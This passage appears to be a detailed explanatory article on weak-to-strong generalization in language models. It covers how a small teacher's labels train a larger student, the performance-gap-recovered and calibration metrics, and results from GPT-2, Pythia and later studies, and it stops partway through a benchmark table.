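# Weak-to-strong generalization in language models: how a strong student's accuracy and calibration relate to its weak teacher's

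## What is measured when a weak model teaches a strong one?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model learns a task from the answers of a smaller, less accurate model and becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, they found it in almost every setting they tried, though its size varied widely. The size also depends on what is measured. Most studies use accuracy, the share of answers that a model gets right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Because neither implies the other, a student can do better than its teacher on one measure and worse on the other.

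The question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer current models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for a human to check that it is safe and does what was requested. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced that research, calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to such systems. True answers are missing in the cases that cause concern, so researchers put a small model in the human's place and use tasks with known answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same reason for working on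 the problem.

### The three models

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which OpenAI described for GPT-2 as predicting the next word from all the previous ones. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task, such as answering yes-or-no questions. For such tasks, Burns and colleagues replace the model's last layer, which normally gives a score to every entry in the vocabulary, with one that has only two outputs.

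The experiment needs a task with true labels and two pretrained models of different size.

1. Fine-tune the small model on true labels from one part of the data. This is the weak teacher.
2. Run the teacher on a second part of the data and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling.
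5. Test all three on further examples, against true labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still follows this recipe two years on, and so does most of the work between.

In the second step, the teacher must label examples it was not trained on, because it can memorise many of the true labels during fine-tuning. Suppose it is right on 70% of new questions but on 98% of the questions it trained on. If it labelled the training questions, the student would receive almost perfect labels, and the experiment would test how well a large model learns from correct labels. The teacher would also be more confident on those questions than on new ones, which would distort any measurement of calibration. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half, train the teacher on one half and have it label the other. They keep items that share a question or a premise in the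 same half, since training on one answer to a question makes the others easier for the teacher to label.

Other groups divide the data slightly differently. EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, adds a fourth part, also with weak labels, to decide when to stop training the student. This is sensible because a person supervising a more capable system would have no true labels to base that decision on. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which combines theorems about accuracy and calibration with experiments on small models, uses three random subsets of 4,000 examples each. The first is for fine-tuning on true labels, the second for weak labels and the third for testing.

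A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score exactly what the teacher scores. Burns and colleagues saw a reason to hope for a higher score, because a large model may already have good internal representations of the task from pretraining. The weak labels would then only have to draw out a skill the model has, rather than teach it a new one. The ceiling used for comparison represents the most that the large model can do with proper labels, though a student can in principle beat it.

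### Labels and the performance gap

Weak labels can be soft or hard. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, the soft label is that pair of numbers and the hard label is "yes". The hard label would be the same whether the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Burns and colleagues use soft labels for 22 language datasets, which they convert to two-class problems. For chess puzzles they use hard labels, each of which is the move the teacher rates most likely.

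Accuracy needs little explanation, except that one has to know the score for guessing. On the balanced two-class datasets of Burns and colleagues it is 50%. To compare the student with both of the other models at once, they define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

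PGR can be computed from any measure of performance, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study, uses excess risk, the error above an unavoidable minimum. If error means one minus accuracy, the result is the same as before, so errors of 30%, 20% and 10% again yield 0.5. If error means squared error, the result can differ, because squared error also depends on the model's confidence.

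The more serious weakness is the denominator. The figures below are invented, but each line describes something that can occur.

| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 84% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 89% | 89.5% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 89% | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 88% | 89% | 2.0 |

The student in the second line is more accurate than the one in the first but has a lower PGR, because its teacher is also more accurate and there was less to recover. Between the third and fourth lines, the student's accuracy differs by half a percentage point and PGR doubles. With 4,000 test examples and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about half a point, so chance alone could produce that difference. In the first line, the same half point would change PGR by only 0.025. In the last line, the student is less accurate than both other models but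 gets an absurd PGR of 2, because the teacher's accuracy is above the ceiling, which makes the denominator negative.

These cases arise in practice. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid wherever the teacher outperforms the ceiling, and reports a dash instead of a value. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied between teachers and used test accuracy for its main results. Researchers can also choose models that suit the measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models partly because of the substantial performance gap between them.

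This problem affects the small models of Yao and colleagues. Their weakest Pythia teacher already gets 92.45% of test examples right, so a student can improve on it by at most 7.55 points. Accuracy itself is the safer measure for these models.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) defines perfect calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy at every level, so of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of how far real models fall from this standard. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its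 share of the predictions.

Take 100 answers. On 60 of them the model has confidence 0.9, and 48 of the 60 are right, so accuracy in this bin is 0.80 and the difference is 0.10. On the other 40 it has confidence 0.6, and 26 are right, so accuracy is 0.65 and the difference is 0.05. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model in this example is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. ECE takes absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. A student can therefore have the same ECE as its teacher but be overconfident where the teacher was underconfident. Only a plot of accuracy against confidence, or the signed difference between them, would show this.

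The choice of bins also affects the measured error. If all 100 answers went into a single bin, average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.74, and the error would shrink to 0.04 because the two mistakes partly cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. In the paper's test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 15 bins suggested an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated image classifier, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Small samples raise the measured error, because random differences between confidence and accuracy do not cancel once one has taken absolute values. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets an ECE above zero, about 0.01 with 4,000 test examples in ten equal bins and accuracy around 0.9. Differences of a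 few thousandths between two models therefore deserve little weight.

A well-calibrated model can still be useless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dog from a cat. A low ECE is therefore not enough reason to choose a weak teacher.

ECE as Guo and colleagues define it also covers only the top answer. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that this is the weakest of the usual notions of calibration. The strictest, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) states it, requires that among all the cases where a model outputs a given list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as its listed probability. Class-by-class calibration, which considers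 the probabilities for each class separately, is stricter than the first and weaker than the second. Kumar and colleagues motivate it with a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something on a long list of other conditions. The top answer is the benign tumour, but the patient and her doctor also want the 10% to be accurate.

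The marginal calibration error, or MCE, captures this. For each class one compares the probability that the model gives to it with how often that class is the true one at that probability. Yao and colleagues average the absolute difference over all examples and then add up the classes:

MCE = sum over classes of the average |predicted probability − actual frequency|

The result lies between 0 and 2. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the measure, square the differences and weight the classes, so their values are on a different scale. Guo and colleagues use the same abbreviation, MCE, for the maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference in any single bin (0.10 in the example above).

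Yao and colleagues remark that with two classes MCE is twice the ECE. This is exact if ECE is computed on the probability of one fixed class, since any error in the probability of "yes" reappears in the probability of "no". It can fail if ECE is computed on the top answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions with confidence 0.8 and is right on 90, then answers "no" to another 100 with confidence 0.8 and is right on 70. It is right on 160 of 200 answers at confidence 0.8, so the ECE on the top answer is zero. But where the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the true frequency was 0.9, and where it gave "yes" 0.2, the true frequency was 0.3. The error is 0.1 for each class, so MCE is 0.2. The theorems about calibration use MCE and the experiments report ECE, so a model can have an ECE of zero in the experiments while the MCE in the theorems is above zero.

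### The distance between two predictions

Training a student on soft labels requires a number for how far its prediction lies from the teacher's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two classes, with teacher probabilities p₁ and p₂ and student probabilities q₁ and q₂, it is

KL(teacher ‖ student) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂)

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions is zero only when the two are identical. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers and the student assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two predictions gives about 0.51. The measure is therefore not symmetric, and a theorem about one direction does not automatically apply to the other.

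Teacher-student disagreement is the KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged over examples, and Yao and colleagues minimise it in training. Burns and colleagues minimise cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising either one gives the same student. With a soft label of 0.9, the divergence is lowest when the student's probability is also 0.9, but with a hard label it reduces to −ln q, where q is the student's probability for the labelled class, and keeps falling until q reaches 1.

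Burns and colleagues define agreement as the share of test examples on which student and teacher choose the same class, so disagreement in this sense is not its opposite. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.55, they choose the same class, but the divergence is about 0.41. If they give it 0.51 and 0.49, they choose different classes, but the divergence is below 0.001. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, whereas the divergence depends on the exact probabilities.

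### GPT-2 and Pythia

Yao and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on two families of openly available models. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, GPT-2, in four sizes. All four were trained on WebText, which contains about 8 million documents (40 gigabytes of text) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score based on upvotes. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second family, which has the same name and was built for research on how models change with training and scale. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Yao and colleagues used the smallest four. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a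 curated collection of English-language datasets.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 117 (later corrected to 124) | 12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 (as first reported) | 24 |
| GPT-2 Large | 762 (as first reported) | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,542 | 48 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 (19 without embeddings) | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 (85 without embeddings) | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 (302 without embeddings) | 24 |
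| Pythia-1B | 1,000 (806 without embeddings) | 16 |

OpenAI later said that its original parameter counts for GPT-2 were wrong. The Pythia counts depend on whether they include embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, which make up most of the parameters in a very small model. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out when comparing model sizes. Pythia-1B is about 14 times as large as Pythia-70M by the full count and about 43 times as large without embeddings.

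Families like these suit the question because their models differ mainly in size. By contrast, Wen and colleagues pair a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model with a 4-billion-parameter base model from a later generation, and EleutherAI pairs models from two developers, so teacher and student also differ in training data and design. Any of these differences could affect what the student learns from the labels. Pythia gives tighter control because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. Its models still differ in shape as well as size, since Pythia-1B has fewer but wider layers than Pythia-410M. Shared training text may also lead teacher and student to make some of the same mistakes, which is less likely when they come from different sources.

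The experiments of Yao and colleagues also cover a narrow range of pretraining compute, the total amount of calculation used to pretrain a model. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so their compute grows roughly with their parameter count, and the two models furthest apart in any pair differ by little more than one order of magnitude. The GPT-4 family models of Burns and colleagues span seven.

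All eight models are very small by current standards. GPT-2 XL set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets in 2019, but in 2026 Wen and colleagues described models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters as small. They chose those models so that a fine-tuning run would take less than two hours. Pythia-70M has about a seventh as many parameters as the smaller of the two. With models this small, a university group can train every pairing of teacher and student, and make as many passes over the weak labels as it likes.

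## How much more accurate than its teacher does the student become, and does the size gap matter?

Burns and colleagues began with plain fine-tuning, which trains the student only to match the weak labels. The student almost always beat its teacher, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

The 22 language datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The chess puzzles come from Lichess, and the model must write the best first move in a given position. In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. This task is the closest to the problem that motivates the research, because developers use such models to score outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The largest models used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

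| Task | PGR across large gaps | PGR at best | PGR as the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | above 0.2 | often above 0.5, with the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers | above 0.4, with small gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | usually about 0.1 | almost never above 0.2 | changes little |

The values for the language datasets are medians, and the datasets differ a good deal. On some, larger models do worse even with true labels. The result for the widest size gap is also uncertain. Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the performance gap when its teacher is at the level of GPT-2, but they also report a median PGR of about 0.25 for their smallest teacher and largest student.

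Burns and colleagues set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while they developed their methods, so they could not have tuned their choices to the results on either. This is one reason to trust the overall pattern.

### Accuracy, gain and PGR

A falling PGR in chess does not imply that larger students play worse. PGR differs from both the student's accuracy and its gain over the teacher (student minus teacher). Some invented figures show how the three can move in different directions.

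| Pair | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, medium student | 60% | 68% | 76% | 8 points | 0.5 |
| Small teacher, large student | 60% | 72% | 90% | 12 points | 0.4 |
| Large teacher, large student | 80% | 86% | 90% | 6 points | 0.6 |

If the small teacher gets a large student instead of a medium one, accuracy and gain both rise, but PGR falls because the ceiling rises faster than the student's accuracy. Accuracy and gain always move together for a fixed teacher, since gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's. If the large student then gets a better teacher, its accuracy and PGR rise but its gain halves.

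In chess, the students' accuracy stayed flat as they grew if the teacher was one of the smallest, and levelled off if the teacher was larger. Burns and colleagues thought it might even decline for the largest students. Even flat accuracy lowers PGR if the ceiling keeps rising. The larger students are capable of higher accuracy in chess, but training on weak labels doesn't bring it out. On the language datasets, the students improved quickly enough that PGR rose even as the gap between the teacher and the ceiling widened.

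The size gap can widen because the student is larger or because the teacher is smaller. On the language datasets, a larger student raised PGR and a smaller teacher lowered it. In chess, both changes lowered PGR. Whether a wider gap helps or hurts can therefore depend on which model changed.

Real results can cause the same confusion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on text-classification labels from Llama-3.2-1B. On test examples from the same source as the training data, accuracy rose from 69.74% for the teacher to 70.23% for the student. On examples from a different source, it rose from 68.17% to 68.60%. The gains were similar, at 0.49 and 0.43 points, but PGR was 0.31 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. PGR differed because the ceiling was only 1.6 points above the teacher on same-source data, compared with 4.0 points on different-source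 data. A reader who saw only the PGR values might conclude that weak supervision had worked nearly three times as well on same-source data. Both gains exceed the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.1 points or less, but they are very small for a student with eight times as many parameters as its teacher.

### Results with open models

The models of Burns and colleagues were not public, so other groups had to test for the effect in different models. EleutherAI tested one pair, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Meta's Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, though in many cases the student stayed below its ceiling. The results varied strongly across datasets, as they had in 2023.

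EleutherAI's training differed from the original study's in using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and in rewarding the student for being confident by default. The confidence reward probably matters little here, because EleutherAI found no convincing difference between it and plain fine-tuning with models of this size. The student has 16 times as many parameters as the teacher, which means 256 times the compute if compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as EleutherAI roughly assumes. That is a gap of between two and three orders of magnitude, compared with seven in the original study. A single pair can't show how the gain changes with size, but it does show that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models and can occur when teacher and student come from different developers.

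In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They ran each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks, for 180 training runs. On average the teachers scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%. The students therefore gained 3.3 points over their teachers, and the PGR computed from these averages is about 0.46. That is close to what Burns and colleagues reported for their better language pairs. The comparison with plain fine-tuning is not exact, however, because Goel and colleagues' objective also included a confidence term.

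Preference data has remained difficult. Wen and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach a 4-billion-parameter one to judge chat replies, mathematical solutions and code. Most standard methods had a PGR of around 0.2. On the chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and got no higher than 0.23. That score is slightly above the range Burns and colleagues found for reward modelling, even though the test data came partly from unfamiliar sources, a condition that lowered PGR in the Llama experiment.

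The 2023 ranking of tasks has held up in newer models: a student recovers about half of the gap on ordinary language classification and far less on human preferences. The trends with size have been tested less well, because none of these studies comes near the original range of compute. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which trains on preferences with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, found that larger students improved more, as in the language results. It also reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size. Its main example is that a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with one of 1.5 billion. This need not contradict the language results, because the comparison changes only the teacher, and a better teacher also raised PGR on the language datasets in 2023. The paper's method differs from plain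 fine-tuning, and one of its comparisons (a 3-billion teacher with a 7-billion student against a 1.5-billion teacher with a 3-billion student) changes both models at once, so it cannot separate the teacher's effect from the student's.

### Size, pretraining and the kind of teacher

Parameter count is a fairly good proxy for what a model has learned within one family, where every model was trained on the same text, but it can be misleading across families.

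Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, held model sizes constant and varied how much pretraining the student had received. The students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. The teachers were fully pretrained models from the same families with about one billion parameters, and the task was to predict human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The first 15 or so versions of Pythia-6.9B failed to beat the teacher, despite having almost seven times as many parameters. These versions cover only about 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved versions more often at the start. Later versions beat the teacher, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. The student therefore needed some pretraining before its larger size helped, but not much.

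Yao, Wang and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier trained on true labels could predict the right answer from each version's internal activations. On the harmlessness data, the classifier's performance explained about 90% of the variation in the Pythia students' accuracy and predicted it better than pretraining loss did. This is less surprising than it looks, because the student in these experiments was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, so the performance of one trained on true labels is close to the student's ceiling. Still, the students improved as that ceiling rose, even though they were trained on weak labels.

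The teacher's size can be just as misleading. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fixed the student and varied only the teacher. In their largest language experiment, 28 smaller models each taught Qwen-7B using Burns and colleagues' training procedure, on three datasets covering science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. Among the teachers whose activations had up to 8,000 dimensions, size was a poor guide to the student's error. A companion experiment on predicting molecular properties suggests why. It used 150 small teachers pretrained on the same molecules, with three widths and between 1 and 50 passes over the data. Some of the narrowest teachers produced better students than wider ones, probably because they had trained for longer.

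A teacher's training can matter more than an even larger difference in size. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions to mathematical problems, using some teachers that had learned to reason at length before answering and others that had not. In most cases, a reasoning teacher with 1.5 billion parameters produced a better student than a non-reasoning teacher with 32 billion, which is 21 times as large. Larger non-reasoning teachers did not produce meaningfully better students, and the gains from making reasoning teachers larger shrank as their size increased. The student here learned from whole solutions instead of single labels, so the numbers do not apply to the classification tasks.

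This is consistent with the 2023 trends. The models Burns and colleagues used shared a general design and a pretraining dataset, so a larger model was nearly always better. In a study that mixes model families and training histories, a larger model is not reliably better, so it makes more sense to compare teachers by measured accuracy than by size.

### Similarity between teacher and student

Two teachers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If the student already makes the same mistakes as its teacher, it may have little to learn. Goel and colleagues tested this idea with a measure of how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

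similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of two-class questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Zero means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often. Goel and colleagues use the models' probabilities instead of their top answers and call the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA.

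Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student was to its teacher before training and found a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and the student's improvement. Students improved far more when they had differed more from their teachers. But this figure exaggerates the role of similarity because improvement is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, so a student that starts far behind its teacher can gain a lot just by catching up. When they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation fell to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation. They also note that their evidence is only correlational. Showing that similarity causes smaller gains would require a way to make a model less similar to its teacher without making it worse.

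In Goel and colleagues' data, the students correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling (the large model fine-tuned on true labels) got wrong. They conclude that the teacher passes on knowledge that the larger model would not have shown even with true labels. A student that kept every answer that either the teacher or the ceiling got right would score 89.2%, which is 2.9 points above the ceiling. The 42.2% probably overstates how much the teacher passes on, because two copies of a large model fine-tuned on true labels also disagree on borderline questions. A second ceiling model would therefore get some of the first one's errors right without a weak teacher. Comparing the students with such a copy would show how much of the effect comes from the teacher.

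Models from the same family tend to make similar kinds of mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) sorted the mistakes of small and large models by type and compared how common each type was, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both models have the same order from most to least common. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.74, 0.78 and 0.81 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Pooling the small models of a family gave 0.88 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen, but the correlation between one family's pooled small models and the other family's large model was only 0.43 to 0.46. These figures compare kinds of mistakes, and two models can struggle with the same kind of problem but fail on different examples. Still, together with the result of Goel and colleagues, they suggest that a teacher from another family might leave the student more to gain. They are also a reason for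 some caution about the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments, in which teacher and student always share a family.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, pairing models from different developers with roughly equal accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. If the student's gains depend on differences between teacher and student, they could become harder to get as models improve.

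Xue and colleagues compare internal representations instead of answers, and their conclusion seems to be the opposite. Their score is

‖P_s (I − P_w)‖

where P_w picks out the patterns in the data that the teacher's representations mainly capture, and P_s does the same for the student. The term I − P_w is what the teacher misses. The score is near zero if the teacher captures everything that the student does, and near one if the student captures a pattern that the teacher lacks altogether. In all their experiments, students made more errors when this score was higher. A teacher that covers more of what the student represents was therefore the better teacher.

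The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Xue and colleagues predict the error of a fixed student, and a teacher with richer representations is likely to give it better labels. Goel and colleagues predict how much a student improves on its own starting point. A good teacher can produce an accurate student that improves only a little, as the large teacher did in the invented example. The score needs no true labels, so it could help someone choose between teachers on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

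### Distillation with a student larger than its teacher

Distillation trains one model to match another model's predictions, usually to compress a large model into a small one. Some recent studies also train a large student on a smaller teacher's predictions. Unlike in the fine-tuning experiments, the student has no earlier pretraining, because distillation is its pretraining. If it beats its teacher, the improvement cannot come from knowledge it had before distillation.

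Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with teachers both smaller and larger than their students. The students learned only from the teacher's predicted probabilities for the next token, which is the closest parallel to training on soft weak labels. Some students predicted real text better than their teachers, which happened when the student was larger than the teacher and distillation data was limited. With enough data, the student approaches an exact copy of its teacher, and Burns and colleagues expect the same of fine-tuning with unlimited weak labels.

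Busbridge and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's size matters separately from its training. They kept the student fixed and varied how they split the teacher's compute between parameters and data. When they plotted the student's loss against the teacher's, all the results fell on one smooth curve, so a small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training were interchangeable if they predicted text equally well. For a simplified type of model, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that a student's error can fall faster with scale than its teacher's, for example when most of the teacher's error comes from chance variation in its training data.

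Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students on both real text and a teacher's predictions, and varied the weight given to each. Their comparison model learned from the real text alone, so it serves as the ceiling. An improvement in this study therefore means that a weak teacher helped a student beat its ceiling, which is much harder than beating the teacher. In one set of experiments, teachers and students all trained on 50 billion tokens and differed only in size. The figures below, for the smallest teacher (0.7 billion parameters), show the relative change from the comparison model, with positive values meaning better performance.

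| Student | Prediction of text like the training data | Prediction of other text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +0.1% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8 billion | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8.0 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

The larger the student, the more the same teacher harmed its predictions of text like the training data. The effect on benchmark accuracy also worsened as students grew, while predictions of other text improved at every size without a clear trend. The benchmark gains are tiny. A 0.7% improvement on an accuracy of about 40% is less than a third of a percentage point. Lu and Liu also tried six weights for the teacher's predictions and reported the best one for each type of test, and that selection alone tends to produce small gains. The large students' losses on text like the training data are harder to dismiss,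 because they remained even at the best weight. That weight was always the lowest one tested, with 80% of the training signal coming from real text.

Lu and Liu agree with Busbridge and colleagues that the teacher's loss alone predicts how well the student learns familiar text, whatever the teacher's size. This does not hold for other text, where smaller teachers trained for longer sometimes helped more than larger teachers with a lower loss. Training a large teacher for too long could also make it less helpful. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the benefit of an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the benchmarks peaked at 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell to 2.8% at 300 billion. Busbridge and colleagues observed a similar decline and found that students had more trouble matching their teachers' predictions as the teachers improved.

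## What do the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments show?

Most of the studies described so far report only the student's accuracy. Yao and colleagues also measured its calibration, in two families of small models, Pythia and GPT-2. In both families, larger teachers produced more accurate students, and long training on weak labels made students less accurate but lowered their calibration error. They also found that calibration error was lowest with a medium-sized teacher, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They presented the work at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and later renamed it *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with the same reported figures.

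### Choosing the harmless reply

Each example in the CAI-Harmless dataset has a prompt and two replies, and the model has to pick the reply marked as preferred. CAI stands for constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant, in which a model, rather than a person, judges which of two replies is better. Yao and colleagues describe the preferred replies as human-preferred. But if the labels came from Anthropic's method, the "true" labels are a model's judgements, which may be more consistent than people's and therefore easier to learn.

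Yao and colleagues add a linear layer to each language model, which turns the model's internal representation of a reply into a single score. The probability that reply A is the preferred one then depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give about 0.82, and swapping the two replies gives 0.18. Because the model scores each reply separately, it cannot do better by favouring whichever reply comes first. An answer counts as correct if the preferred reply gets a probability above 0.5.

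Training minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's label to the student's prediction, which discourages the student from being more confident in the right answer than its teacher was. If the teacher gave the preferred reply a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.82, the student's loss is about 0.04.

The teachers and the ceiling models are trained on the same 4,000 true labels. Each training step uses a batch of 32 examples, and Yao and colleagues stop after one pass over the data (125 steps) to avoid overfitting. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, is 0.00001, and the text is limited to 512 tokens.

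Each family has four models, which makes six pairs in which the student is larger than the teacher. Yao and colleagues plot the results for these pairs as curves and give exact figures only for the smallest model of each family, fine-tuned on true labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of 4,000 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 302 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 Base | 90.95% | 362 | 0.042 |

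Pythia-70M has little more than half as many parameters as GPT-2 Base but is 1.5 points more accurate, a difference of more than twice its standard error. Size is again a poor guide to accuracy across model families, perhaps because the Pythia models were pretrained on much more text.

### Accuracy under larger teachers

A given student was more accurate when its teacher was larger. Burns and colleagues had found the same on their language datasets. This result also agrees with a theorem by Yao and colleagues that relates the student's error to the teacher's.

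Other Pythia results support this. *EnsemW2S* (2024), a study of teachers made up of several weak models, used Pythia models on Quartz, a set of two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another. With a random split of the data, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia student reached the following accuracies.

| Teacher | Accuracy of Pythia-1.4B as student |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 52.2% |
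| Pythia-410M | 59.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 62.9% |

On Quartz, the two smallest teachers are almost useless. None of their students, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, got above 53%, and guessing would get 50%. The student's accuracy rises clearly only once the teacher has 410 million parameters. Pythia-70M, one of the two smallest, is a competent teacher on CAI-Harmless, so results from one of these tasks may not carry over to the other.

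Biderman and colleagues tested the Pythia models on standard benchmarks about two-thirds of the way through pretraining, without fine-tuning them. Given their results, the 92.45% on CAI-Harmless looks surprising.

| Benchmark | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 21.4% | 36.8% | 50.0% | 54.9% |
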